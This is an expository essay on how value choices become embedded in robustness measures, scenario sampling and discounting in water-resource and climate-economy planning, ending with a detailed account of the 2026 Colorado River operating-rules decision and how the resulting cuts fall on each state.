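In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues break robustness measures into three choices. The analyst decides what to record in each future (the raw result, the regret, or whether the plan passes), which futures to count, and how to combine them. Counting only the worst future is very cautious, while counting them all is less so. They suggest satisficing measures where there is a hard limit, such as a city's need for water, and regret where people worry about paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. This advice is sensible, but it would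 lead people who fear shortages and people who fear high water bills to choose different measures.

### How often the measures disagree

McPhail and colleagues also counted disagreements in three earlier planning problems: 72 water-supply plans for Adelaide, 19 operating rules for Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood plans for a fictional Dutch river called the Waas. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the same plan higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the measures agreed.

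| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Worst case and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

Some changes of measure have little effect on the answer. Average performance and largest regret agreed on at least 89 percent of pairs in all five columns. The low figure for Adelaide in the second row exaggerates the conflict, because a tie under only one of the two measures counts as a disagreement. Many of the Adelaide plans met demand in no year of their worst future, so the worst-case measure ranked them as equal.

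Agreement also depends on the problem. On the Waas, even the best-case and worst-case measures mostly agreed, which happens when some plans outperform others in nearly every future. An analyst therefore has to check agreement on each new problem. Two measures that agree on most pairs of plans can still rank different plans first. For Adelaide, 5 percent of the pairs is about 128 pairs, and one of them could include the top plan.

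The comparison left out satisficing measures. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, by Herman and colleagues, compared two regret measures with two satisficing measures for urban water supply in North Carolina. The two regret measures tended to agree, but the plan that ranked as most robust on one of them was among the least robust on a satisficing measure. This reversal shows how large a disagreement can be, but one case in one region can't establish how common such disagreements are.

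Herman and colleagues recommend using a satisficing measure that combines several requirements, after careful discussion with the people affected. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) prefer several measures. In *How robust is a robust policy?*, they compared five measures on a plan for Europe's energy system and found it especially useful to report average performance separately from how much performance varies. Each extra measure gives people more information but also another trade-off to settle.

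An example from the Colorado River shows how a satisficing measure can hide a large loss. In *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* (2023), Bonham and colleagues tested 463 policies for cutting water deliveries from Lake Mead when its level falls. They ran each policy in 500 futures that varied river flow, demand and starting reservoir levels. They set three thresholds: Lake Mead had to stay above 1,000 feet at least 90 percent of the time, Lake Powell had to stay above 3,490 feet at least 95 percent of the time, and the average annual shortage downstream had to stay below 600,000 acre-feet.

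Bonham and colleagues took the policies that were Pareto-optimal on the three satisficing measures and kept the 14 that met each threshold in at least 70 percent of futures. They then compared these policies' largest annual shortages in any future. Five had severe shortages, about a million acre-feet larger than those of the other nine. An analyst who used only the satisficing measures could have recommended one of those five as robust.

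However, the example's first step scored average shortages, while the second scored maximum shortages and also switched to a worst-case measure. Some of the surprise therefore came from an objective that the first step had left out. The example is also a demonstration by the software's designers, so it can't show how often ordinary users would miss such a problem. The federal Bureau of Reclamation has since adopted the software for its planning.

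### The sampled futures affect who looks vulnerable

The town's choice between the dam, recycling and the mixture also depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the severe drought, the dam is best in every future, so its regret is zero and it ranks first on every measure in the table. If the analyst instead includes three severe droughts like the first, recycling has the best average, 76.5 percent against 66.7 for the dam, but the largest regrets stay the same.

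Planners often try to avoid this choice with a "scenario-neutral" design, varying each uncertain factor independently and treating all combinations as equally likely. Quinn and colleagues questioned that approach in a 2020 study of hundreds of water rights holders in the Upper Colorado River Basin. They compared four ways of sampling future conditions, some centred on the past century's records and others based on climate projections or on much older droughts reconstructed from natural evidence.

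According to Terri Cook's 2020 summary in Eos, the pattern of shortages among users and the factors that seemed most important to monitor could both vary starkly between the four designs. Reed (2020), a co-author of the study, concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and recommends varying the sampling design as well as the futures.

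Which factors appear most important can depend on the ranges the analyst samples. Suppose shortages depend equally on rainfall and demand, the two vary independently, and their effects add up. If the analyst samples both over equally wide ranges, each accounts for half of the variation in shortages. Doubling the range for rainfall quadruples its contribution, so rainfall now accounts for 80 percent of the variation and demand for 20. A water board might then spend its monitoring budget on rain gauges instead of tracking demand, even though nothing about the river has changed.

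The range of conditions to simulate is partly a factual judgement, and better climate science could narrow it. But when people cannot agree on the probabilities, the decision to include a very severe drought also determines how strongly the analysis favours caution. The burden of that caution may fall on people other than those it protects.

Water users also differ in how much shortage they would accept. *Defining robustness, vulnerabilities, and consequential scenarios for diverse stakeholder interests* (Hadjimichael and colleagues, 2020) found that the robustness of users in the same basin varied significantly with the size and frequency of shortage they would accept. Its method let analysts explore different limits for each user after running the simulations. Reed adds that neighbouring farmers with similar water rights can face very different risks, which an average for "agriculture"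 would hide. An advisor that reported one satisficing score for the whole basin would be choosing whose limit to apply and whose shortages to hide in an average.

### Running several framings side by side

Leaving out the weights in these studies moved the value choices into the objectives, thresholds, robustness measures and sampled ranges. The remedy in *Rival framings* is to write several plausible framings, search for plans under each, and score all the plans on everyone's objectives. People can then see whether a plan looks good only under the framing that produced it.

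Other researchers have used the method to expose choices that are more openly political. *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) compares two framings. In one, a reservoir must release a minimum flow for the river before meeting people's demand. The other drops this priority. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems* (Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to scenario discovery, so that analysts can try different definitions of a harmful drought before choosing which scenarios to present.

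The full method takes a lot of computing time, about 2.1 million hours on supercomputers for the four Red River searches. If those are hours on a single processor core, an ordinary machine with eight equally fast cores would need about 30 years. Most of that time goes to searching for new plans, and scoring existing plans on another formula takes much less. Each search for the 1,000-year framings simulated about 32 million candidate rules. Testing 1,000 finished plans on 100,000 years of flows takes about 0.3 percent as much simulation as one such search.

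A water board or an AI advisor could therefore feasibly run at least the second check. That check would have shown that several worst-case plans let the 100-year flood over Hanoi's dikes. But it could not have produced the safer plans, which came from a new search with a different flood objective.

Whoever writes the framings also decides which objectives to include. All four Red River framings scored power, water shortages and floods, but none had a separate objective for wildlife along the river. Adding framings also gives people more plans to compare. Quinn and colleagues thinned each Pareto set to about 100 plans for display, which still left around 400 in total. An AI advisor that wrote the framings could hide a preference in them, just as it could when choosing which plans to show. None of these studies tested an AI advisor, so this risk is an inference from how the method works.

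The Red River comparison also assumed that the climate would not change. *Exploring How Changing Monsoonal Dynamics and Human Pressures Challenge Multireservoir Management* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2018) later tested operating rules designed for a stable climate in a much wider range of futures. Hydropower remained robust, but higher average flows, a stronger monsoon cycle and more variation from year to year all threatened flood protection. Combining four framings with four ways of sampling the future would require 16 sets of results, and people would still have to decide which should count.

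## Climate-economy models and the weights they contain

The best-known models of climate policy combine two or three centuries of costs and damages into one number, whereas the Red River studies kept power, water shortages and floods as separate objectives. The economist William Nordhaus built the most influential of these models, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), in the early 1990s. Its main value weights are explicit in its formula, and economists have argued about them in public for about twenty years.

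### From emissions to a single welfare score

For each period, the model calculates how much the economy produces and how much carbon dioxide it emits, after subtracting the share that a policy removes. Emissions raise the temperature. A damage function converts the warming into lost output, and another formula gives the cost of cutting emissions. People consume or invest whatever output is left. The last step converts consumption into welfare:

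welfare = sum over all years of: population × U(c) / (1 + δ)^t

Here c is consumption per person, t is years from now, and U is utility, which rises more slowly as people get richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, reduces the weight of future people's utility only because they live later. A program searches for the schedule of emission cuts that maximizes the sum.

A second number, η, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, an extra dollar adds half as much utility for someone who is twice as rich, and at η = 2 it adds a quarter as much. Economists often call η inequality aversion.

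DICE treats the whole world as one average consumer, but its regional versions have to weigh regions against each other. If people in one region consume ten times as much as people in another, then at η = 1 a dollar lost in the poorer region should count ten times as much. Nordhaus's regional model, RICE, has used "Negishi weights", which cancel this difference so that a dollar counts the same everywhere. These weights keep the model from recommending large transfers from rich regions to poor ones. They also remove the aversion to inequality between regions but keep it between generations.

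### What a century does to 1,000 dollars

The welfare formula implies a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses shrink when an analyst compares them with present ones. Economists calculate it with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. A dollar loses δ percent of its value for each year it is delayed because its recipients live later, and about η × g percent because they are richer.

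Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used δ = 0.1, η = 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus's settings from the same period, δ = 1.5 and η = 2, give 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent. A century from now, 1,000 dollars of damage counts as about 249 dollars today at 1.4 percent and about 5 dollars at 5.5 percent, so spending 100 dollars now to prevent it is worthwhile only at the lower rate.

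Part of this gap comes from the growth forecasts. If an analyst changes Stern's δ, η and growth rate to Nordhaus's, in that order, δ adds 1.4 percentage points, η adds 1.3 and growth adds 1.4. If growth changes first, it adds only 0.7. Most of the difference therefore comes from δ and η, but a reader who sees only "5.5 percent" can't tell how much. Nordhaus set δ and η to match the returns people earn on investments, so he would dispute that they are ethical choices, but using those returns to weigh the interests of people not yet born is a value choice.

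Raising η from 1 to 2 in Stern's settings cuts the 249 dollars to about 70. This greater concern about inequality reduces the weight on future damage because future people are richer in the model. If they were poorer, the effect would reverse.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists who had published on discounting to give a value for each part of the discounting rule and the rate they would recommend. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers.

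| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts contacted | 627 | 46 |
| Responses used | 197 | 29 |
| Recommended a discount rate | 181 | 11 |
| Recommended rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Recommended rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Pure time preference (δ), median | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Aversion to inequality (η), median | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on ethical rather than market arguments, mean | 61.5% | 78.5% |

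Individual economists recommended discount rates from 0 to 10 percent. They chose values of δ from 0 to 8 percent, with 38 percent of the economists choosing 0.1 percent or less. They answered in 2014, so their forecasts of growth and interest rates are dated. So few philosophers answered that the match between their means and the economists' is weak evidence that the two groups agree.

The experts agreed more about which rates they could accept. A rate of 2 percent was acceptable to 77 percent of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who answered that question. That rate is fairly robust across these experts' value positions, in the sense that most of them could accept it. About 92 percent of the economists would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent, but rates within that range value future damage very differently. Damage of 1,000 dollars a century from now counts as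 370 dollars today at 1 percent and 52 dollars at 3 percent.

The surveys also show a risk in asking people for their weights and calculating a recommendation from them. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own answers into the Ramsey rule, the median result was 3 percent, but the median rate the economists recommended was 2 percent. Many wanted to adjust for uncertainty or for nature becoming scarcer, factors that the simple rule leaves out. An AI advisor that asked them only for δ, η and g would have returned a rate that many of them did not endorse.

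Some philosophers rejected the format altogether, and only 15 of the 29 gave any numbers. One proposed setting η to zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and to 1.5 for all other effects, which a model with a single η cannot represent.

Nesje and colleagues then ran an updated version of DICE with the survey answers. The philosophers' median δ and η led to warming of about 1.4 degrees in 2100 and a cost of $219 per ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The economists' medians led to almost the same warming path and a cost of $227. The philosophers' lower δ gave the future more weight, but their higher η offset much of this.

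However, no philosopher in the survey held that median pair of values. When the researchers instead ran the model for each of the ten philosophers who gave both numbers and took the median path, the cost fell to 112 dollars and warming rose to 1.8 degrees. The figure for economists fell to 130 dollars. Taking the median after running the model, rather than before, nearly halved the cost, although nobody's values had changed.

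### DICE with four objectives

In *Climate risk management requires explicit representation of societal trade-offs*, Garner, Reed and Keller (2016) kept the usual welfare objective in DICE and added three more: a high chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees, low climate damage and low spending on emission cuts. They scored each plan in 100 futures that differed in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and found 2,914 Pareto-optimal plans.

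The standard plan, which maximises only expected welfare, cut emissions slowly. Of the other three single-objective plans, it most resembled the one that minimised only spending on emissions cuts. The welfare formula balances damage against spending, but discounting shrinks later damage so much that spending largely decides the result. The plan also performed badly on the 2-degree goal, and Garner and colleagues doubt that the welfare formula gave that goal any weight. Someone who saw only this "optimal" plan would not know how the formula weighed these objectives.

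None of the four plans that maximised a single objective did well on all the others. The researchers picked two intermediate plans as examples. One greatly reduced damage and improved the odds of staying below 2 degrees, with a fairly modest loss of welfare. This plan is the closest in the study to one that people with different priorities could accept, but the researchers didn't ask any such people whether they would accept it.

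A slow start can also rule out options. When the researchers let emission cuts change by at most 20 percent every five years, the plans that had been best for limiting damage and for meeting the 2-degree goal were no longer feasible. People who later put more weight on those goals could not make those plans feasible again by changing the formula.

The four objectives still contain some of the old weights. The damage and spending objectives sum future amounts discounted at the model's own interest rate, so a person who rejects discounting has no objective that measures undiscounted damage. The 2-degree objective avoids discounting but is a satisficing measure, so it treats 2.1 degrees and 5 degrees of warming as the same failure. All four objectives are also global totals, so they do not show which countries pay or suffer.

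### Paths to a "tolerable" future

*Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action* (Lamontagne et al., 2019) found that rapid emissions cuts are very expensive in the near term and have little effect on warming then, while the warming that later generations experience depends mostly on earlier cuts. Measures that add up results over time often hide this difference in timing, since two plans can have the same total even when a present-day taxpayer would be better off under one and someone born in 2080 under the other.

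The study explored 5.2 million scenarios. "Tolerable" meant limiting warming to 2 degrees by 2100, according to Tufts Now's *Acting Now on Climate Change Is Our Best Shot at Tolerable Future* (2019). Future Hindsight's *Achieving Tolerable Climate*, a podcast page about the work, reports that an even chance of a tolerable climate and economy required net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. Slower paths were therefore tolerable in fewer than half of the futures.

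The paths are robust across futures only by that standard. A government willing to accept 2.5 degrees would get a later deadline from the same simulations, and one that set a stricter limit on costs might find that no path passed. The world is also far from net zero, and 2030 is only a few years away. Once every available plan fails a threshold in most futures, the threshold does little to help people choose among them.

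### Principles of justice in one model

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built a model called JUSTICE, which divides the world into 57 regions and lets analysts change the rule for combining the regions' welfare. Kwakkel, one of its developers, lists four rules. A utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility, and a prioritarian rule gives extra weight to the worst off. A sufficientarian rule counts utility above a minimum level, and an egalitarian rule depends on how unequal the distribution is.

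*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment that varied only the weights on two global objectives and used none of these rules. The researchers combined the regions into twelve groups and gave each group a learning program. In every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each program chose how much of its group's emissions to cut and how much output to invest. All twelve programs received the same two rewards, one for global output and one for low temperature. The researchers trained the programs with 100 pairs of weights and found 22 Pareto-optimal policies.

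The comparison model was RICE50+, a regional model that maximises one welfare objective and returns one policy. That policy fell near the middle of the 22 policies, so someone using only RICE50+ would have seen a moderate plan but not the more ambitious or cheaper ones on either side. It also delayed most emission cuts, which peaked only around 2150, and made emissions much more unequal between regions than the compromise policy from JUSTICE did.

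The compromise policy also did slightly better than RICE50+ on both objectives, but this is weak evidence for the method because the two models simulate the climate differently. The inequality result should also be interpreted cautiously because it compares regions rather than people. Equal emissions from two regions would be very unequal per person if one had five times the population of the other.

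The experiment also shows that a method meant to avoid weights can still contain them. The learning algorithm found its policies by maximising weighted sums, so it could not reliably find a compromise like plan C in the reservoir example, which does not rank first under any weights. The output reward added up dollars across regions, which gave a dollar the same weight in a rich region as in a poor one. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a linear formula, and call for studies with real decision makers and for separate fairness objectives.

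Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) varied the principle of justice directly in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, computing one Pareto set under a utilitarian rule and another under a prioritarian one. The prioritarian plans cut emissions more deeply in every socioeconomic scenario and assigned more of the cuts to developed regions, while the utilitarian plans spread them more evenly.

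Differences in values explained more than half of the variation in how far the plans cut emissions by 2050. Assumptions about population and the economy came next, and uncertainty about the climate's response mattered least. Towards the end of the century, the socioeconomic assumptions became more important. Each factor's share depends on how widely the researchers varied it, as with rainfall and demand in the Colorado example. But if the ranking holds, better climate science alone will not settle how far to cut emissions by 2050.

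When the Delft researchers rescored the utilitarian plans by the prioritarian rule and vice versa, they found plans in both sets with similarly high scores on both kinds of welfare and on temperature. But plans with nearly equal scores divided the burden differently. Among the plans that did best on temperature, the utilitarian one put most of the burden on sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and almost none on Russia, while the prioritarian one shifted it to richer countries. Negotiators who compared only the scores would miss this difference, which is the issue most likely to divide them.

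Another Delft study, *Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation*, compared four ethical premises, each with welfare gains and losses either combined or kept separate. Whether gains and losses were combined affected the recommended paths more than the choice of premise did. An advisor that let users choose among the four premises but always combined gains and losses would therefore be making the more influential choice for them.

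### The case for one published number

Many economists would reply that a declared discount rate is easier to challenge than a display of 2,914 plans. Stern and Nordhaus could argue about δ because both had published their values for it. Harsanyi's theorem also supports using a single welfare formula, for people who accept its conditions. Governments make many decisions that each affect emissions slightly, from power plant rules to drilling permits. They can't negotiate over the Pareto set for every one, and without a common number they might pay 300 dollars to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide in one rule and refuse to pay 50 in the next.

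The social cost of carbon is the money value today of all the future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. An analyst can calculate it by running a model with and without the extra ton, then discounting the difference in damage. US federal agencies began using such estimates in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

Challenges to the published number often concerned the discount rate. Nesje and colleagues report that the first Trump administration showed that raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent reduced the cost to one-seventh. New York State lowered its rate from 3 to 2 percent and raised its figure from 40 dollars to 125. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later set a central estimate of 190 dollars, using a rate that starts at 2 percent and declines.

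The federal government no longer has a uniform figure. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group that maintained it. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, then told agencies not to put a money value on damage from greenhouse gases, with few or no exceptions. Clark, who was acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, gave the choice of discount rate as one reason. He argued that highly uncertain dollar figures mislead the public when officials weigh them against more concrete costs. Friedman reported that Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the measure, replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

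Clark's objection could have led agencies to report tons of carbon dioxide beside dollars and leave the trade-off open, much as in Pareto exploration. But the memo also tells agencies to analyze greenhouse gases only as far as the law requires, and to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more, so harm to people abroad usually gets a weight of zero.

Leaving climate damage out of a cost-benefit total has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Suppose repealing a rule saves companies 100 dollars for each extra ton of carbon dioxide emitted. The repeal has a net cost of 90 dollars a ton if climate damage is valued at 190 dollars a ton, but a net benefit of 100 dollars if the damage is left out. The omission is still a value choice, and it is harder to challenge because there is no number to dispute. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025)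 reported an early case, in which the EPA proposed repealing carbon limits for power plants and its economic analysis put no value on the resulting climate damage.

In February 2026 the US government went further and revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health. That finding had created the legal duty to regulate them, as Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* According to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, by September another repeal had laid the legal groundwork for the EPA to abandon climate regulation completely, but it was still unclear whether the courts would allow it.

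## The Colorado River decision of 2026

The Bureau of Reclamation was using the planning methods to choose new operating rules for the Colorado River while other federal agencies were leaving climate damage out of their cost-benefit totals. Reclamation runs Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, and Hoover Dam, which holds back Lake Mead. The river supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven states and Mexico. The decision is the fullest public test of the methods so far, although officials, not an AI advisor, made the recommendation.

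The states hold rights to more water than the river now carries. According to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*, a 1922 compact granted 7.5 million acre-feet a year each to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1,233 cubic metres. The negotiators based the shares on an average flow of 18 million acre-feet a year, but the river averaged 12.1 million from 2016 to 2025.

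Reclamation had already applied the methods in its 2012 *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study*, and RAND published a report on robust strategies for the river the next year. But the 2012 study did not set operating rules. The rules in force dated from 2007 and expired in 2026, and Reclamation had to prepare an environmental impact statement before replacing them.

### 1,200 futures for each alternative

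The Bureau of Reclamation set out its method for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) in *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft statement of January 2026. Analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow, called traces, with three starting levels of reservoir storage to produce 1,200 futures, each running from January 2027 to December 2060. They simulated every alternative set of rules in each future, using separate models for electricity, water temperature, invasive smallmouth bass, dust and other effects.

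They did not assign probabilities to the futures, because scientists expect a drier river but do not agree on how much drier or how soon. They then scored each alternative with a satisficing measure, the share of futures in which it met a performance goal. Each goal specified a quantity to track, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. One goal was for Lake Powell's monthly level to stay above 3,500 feet in 100 percent of months, so a single month below that level in 34 years counted as a failure. The Bureau of Reclamation also charted other frequencies for this goal, so readers who would tolerate an occasional bad month could see those results too.

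The draft contains more than 100 analyses of this kind, covering 17 "resources" such as water deliveries, fish and air quality. But Reclamation's appendix uses the short definition of deep uncertainty, which leaves out disagreement about values. The analyses therefore tested only whether alternatives were robust across futures.

### A warning about Lake Powell

Reclamation used PRIM, the box-peeling algorithm from the lake example, to find the conditions under which each alternative failed. It applied PRIM to one flow statistic at a time to keep each result easy to explain. The 15 statistics included the flow in the driest year and the average flow in the driest ten-year period. For each statistic, the program set a cut-off so that about 90 percent of the futures on the safe side met the goal. Analysts then kept the statistic that best predicted failure on average across the alternatives.

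One alternative, called Supply Driven, would base each year's release from Lake Powell mainly on the river's average flow over the previous three years. The analysis found that under this rule the lake would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so a repeat of that drought would probably be enough. That level matters because Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate power below 3,490 feet, and water can then leave only through outlet works that may not be reliable in extended use.

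A farmer in Arizona and an official in Colorado can both check this result against the flow record, even if they disagree about how likely another such drought is. An AI advisor could usefully report the weak points in its plans in the same form.

The margin is only 0.1 million acre-feet a year, though, or less than 1 percent of the flow. Reclamation says the result does not depend on any one set of traces being correct, but the exact cut-off can still depend on the mix of futures. Suppose 270 of the 300 futures on the safe side, or 90 percent, meet the goal. If analysts add 100 very wet futures that all meet it, the share rises to 92.5 percent, and the cut-off can move to a drier value before the share falls back to 90. A small move like this could put the drought of 2012 to 2021 on the safe side.

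The cut-off also doesn't determine whether to reject Supply Driven. Keeping more water in Lake Powell means sending less downstream, so people who agree about the drought risk can still disagree about whether avoiding it justifies the smaller releases.

### Who set the goals

Reclamation set the goals for river flow and water deliveries itself. For many other resources, it began working with outside specialists in May 2024 and held three to six meetings on each. It names federal agencies, a federal research centre for the Grand Canyon and consulting firms as participants. This list, which is incomplete, includes no state or tribal government. Specialists can say at what water temperature smallmouth bass will spread, but deciding how many years of spread to tolerate is a value choice.

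An online tool, described in Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*, gave the public more control over thresholds. Users could design rules for the two reservoirs, set their own performance requirements and see how often their rules met them. The tool covered more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, future demand and starting storage. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 strategies.

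The Bureau of Reclamation credits the tool with a major role in shaping the delivery cuts and reservoir releases in one alternative, Maximum Operational Flexibility. In another, Enhanced Coordination, the tool helped Reclamation, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service define the goals behind the Lake Powell rules. Reclamation is describing its own tool, but it is specific about what the tool changed.

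The tool reveals much less about what people in the basin value. All strategies were anonymous, so users could keep their bargaining positions from rivals, but nobody could tell which goals farmers, cities or tribes preferred. Users eventually entered more than 500 strategies, which informed the alternatives, although Reclamation did not count use of the tool as formal input.

### Which plans and effects the analysis left out

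The draft compared five alternatives, and the final statement of July 2026 added a sixth, which Reclamation preferred. The table draws on the Bureau of Reclamation's chapter comparing them, *Description of Alternatives* (2026). The cuts are the largest yearly reductions in water deliveries below Lake Mead, in millions of acre-feet, and include assumed cuts to Mexico. The last column covers "critically dry" futures, in which the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year from 2027 to 2036.

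| Alternative | Origin | Largest cut | Months Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | Required by law for comparison | 0.6 | Under 50% |
| Basic Coordination | Designed to need no new agreements among water users | 1.48 | 20% |
| Supply Driven | Talks with the seven states in 2025 | 2.1 | 35% |
| Enhanced Coordination | Ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others | 3.0 | 72% |
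| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Proposal from conservation groups | 4.0 | 87% |
| Preferred, as modelled | Added in spring 2026 | 3.6 | 62% |

This list omits the states' rival plans. The Upper and Lower Basin states each submitted proposals in 2024 and revised them that winter. After preliminary modelling, Reclamation concluded that none of them gave an adequate basis for running the two reservoirs together. That conclusion may well have been right, but without those plans, no state could use the main comparison to see how far each alternative fell short of the plan it wanted.

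The analysis was also limited in the alternatives and effects it covered. The alternatives specify at most 350,000 acre-feet a year of water savings by Upper Basin users, less than a tenth of the largest Lower Basin cut. Many commenters probably saw the split between the basins as the main issue. Commenters also asked the Bureau of Reclamation to study effects on the Salton Sea, a shrinking lake in California that depends on farm runoff. The Bureau's *Affected Environment and Environmental Consequences* (2026) gives reasons for leaving those effects out, but the omission still gave them a weight of zero in the comparison.

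The public commented on the draft until 2 March 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* counts 18,127 submissions, of which 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters. One submission, the Conservation Groups' *Joint Comment Letter on the Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), urged Reclamation to combine the elements that the analysis showed to work rather than pick one alternative. None of the comments could address the preferred alternative, because Reclamation had not yet published it.

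### A balance without published weights

*Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* confirms that the final statement kept the 400 flow traces. Reclamation chose five measures to summarise the trade-offs: how often Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, how often Lake Mead stays above 975 feet, how often the Lower Basin avoids the very large cuts that come when Lake Mead is nearly too low to release water, the average yearly shortage, and the average release from Glen Canyon Dam. A chart shows each alternative as a line running across five vertical axes, and lines that cross each other mark a trade-off.

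The chart has separate panels for four ranges of river flow, from conditions like the past decade to critically dry, so readers can look at the future they expect without accepting anyone else's estimate of how likely it is. But they cannot apply their own values in the same way, because the chart does not show which alternative suits someone who cares more about deliveries than storage. The choice of measures also affects the impression the chart gives. On three of the five axes, alternatives score better by keeping water in the reservoirs, while effects on fish, recreation and tribal resources appear only elsewhere in the statement.

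The Lake Mead threshold was also a choice. Reclamation's operating principles call for protective action when the lake is likely to fall below 1,000 feet, but the chart counts a month at 980 feet as a success.

Reclamation's rationale for the preferred alternative gives no value weights, but states several times that the alternative "appropriately balances" the trade-offs. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), the formal Record of Decision, repeats the phrase when explaining the decision and also gives no weights. Both documents still suggest an order of priorities. They commit to "robust protection of critical infrastructure" but only to "considering" harm to water users, and one of the operating principles is that critical federal infrastructure must be protected. Protecting the dams therefore works more like a constraint than one objective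 among several.

A reader can partly infer the weights behind the choice. In critically dry futures, Lake Mead stays above 975 feet in 51 percent of months under the preferred alternative and 44 percent under Maximum Operational Flexibility. Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet in 62 and 87 percent of months, respectively. On a weighted sum of these two measures alone, the preferred alternative scores higher only if Lake Mead gets more than 78 percent of the weight. Officials may have given more weight to the preferred alternative's smaller average shortages, or to performance in less severe droughts, but they have not published the weights that would show which.

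One reasonable defence of leaving weights out is that the Secretary of the Interior has to follow a Supreme Court decree, a treaty with Mexico and duties to tribes, and some of those obligations cannot be traded off against other goals. Officials could still have said which limits came from the law and how they chose among the alternatives that met those limits. An AI advisor could fail in the same way if it displayed every trade-off accurately and then recommended one plan as a good balance without saying how it weighed them.

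The preferred alternative is also a ten-year framework rather than a fixed set of rules. It allows Lower Basin cuts of up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year and yearly releases from Lake Powell of between 5 and 12 million acre-feet, and specific rules are to be set about every two years. Reclamation could simulate only one version of the framework, and the 62 percent in the table is the result for that version. The Record of Decision expressly does not adopt the shortage volumes, division of cuts or conservation activities that Reclamation assumed in the simulation.

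### Who gets less water

The Department of the Interior, Reclamation's parent department, signed the Record of Decision on 21 August 2026 and issued the rules for 2027 and 2028 the same day. The rules cut deliveries to the Lower Basin states by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, a sixth of the normal 7.5 million.

Reclamation's chart shows the average shortage but not how the states would divide the cut. The first column of figures below comes from the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) and applies if the three states carry out their own sharing proposal. The second divides the same cut by the percentages Reclamation assumed for later years. Those percentages are based on the legal priority system, in which holders of newer rights generally lose water first.

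| State | States' sharing proposal (acre-feet) | Priority system (acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 |
| Total | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 |

The total shortage is the same, but under the priority system Arizona loses about 400,000 more acre-feet a year and California loses nothing. Reclamation published the assumptions behind both divisions, so it did not conceal the difference. But someone who compared alternatives by average shortage would have missed how much each state loses, which is probably what matters most to that state. The global scores of the JUSTICE climate plans had the same problem.

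The Upper Basin has no comparable mandatory cut. Its contributions under Reclamation's framework are voluntary and can reach 200,000 acre-feet a year, depending on how much water the river carries. The government may also release extra water from upstream reservoirs to keep Lake Powell from falling too low.

### The states' reactions

The two basins objected to different things. During the negotiations, the Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts across the whole river. The Upper Basin states replied that their users already go short whenever the snowpack is poor. After the final statement came out, the Upper Basin states jointly said that reservoir operations must "be based on the river's actual supply" instead of on demand, The Fence Post reported.

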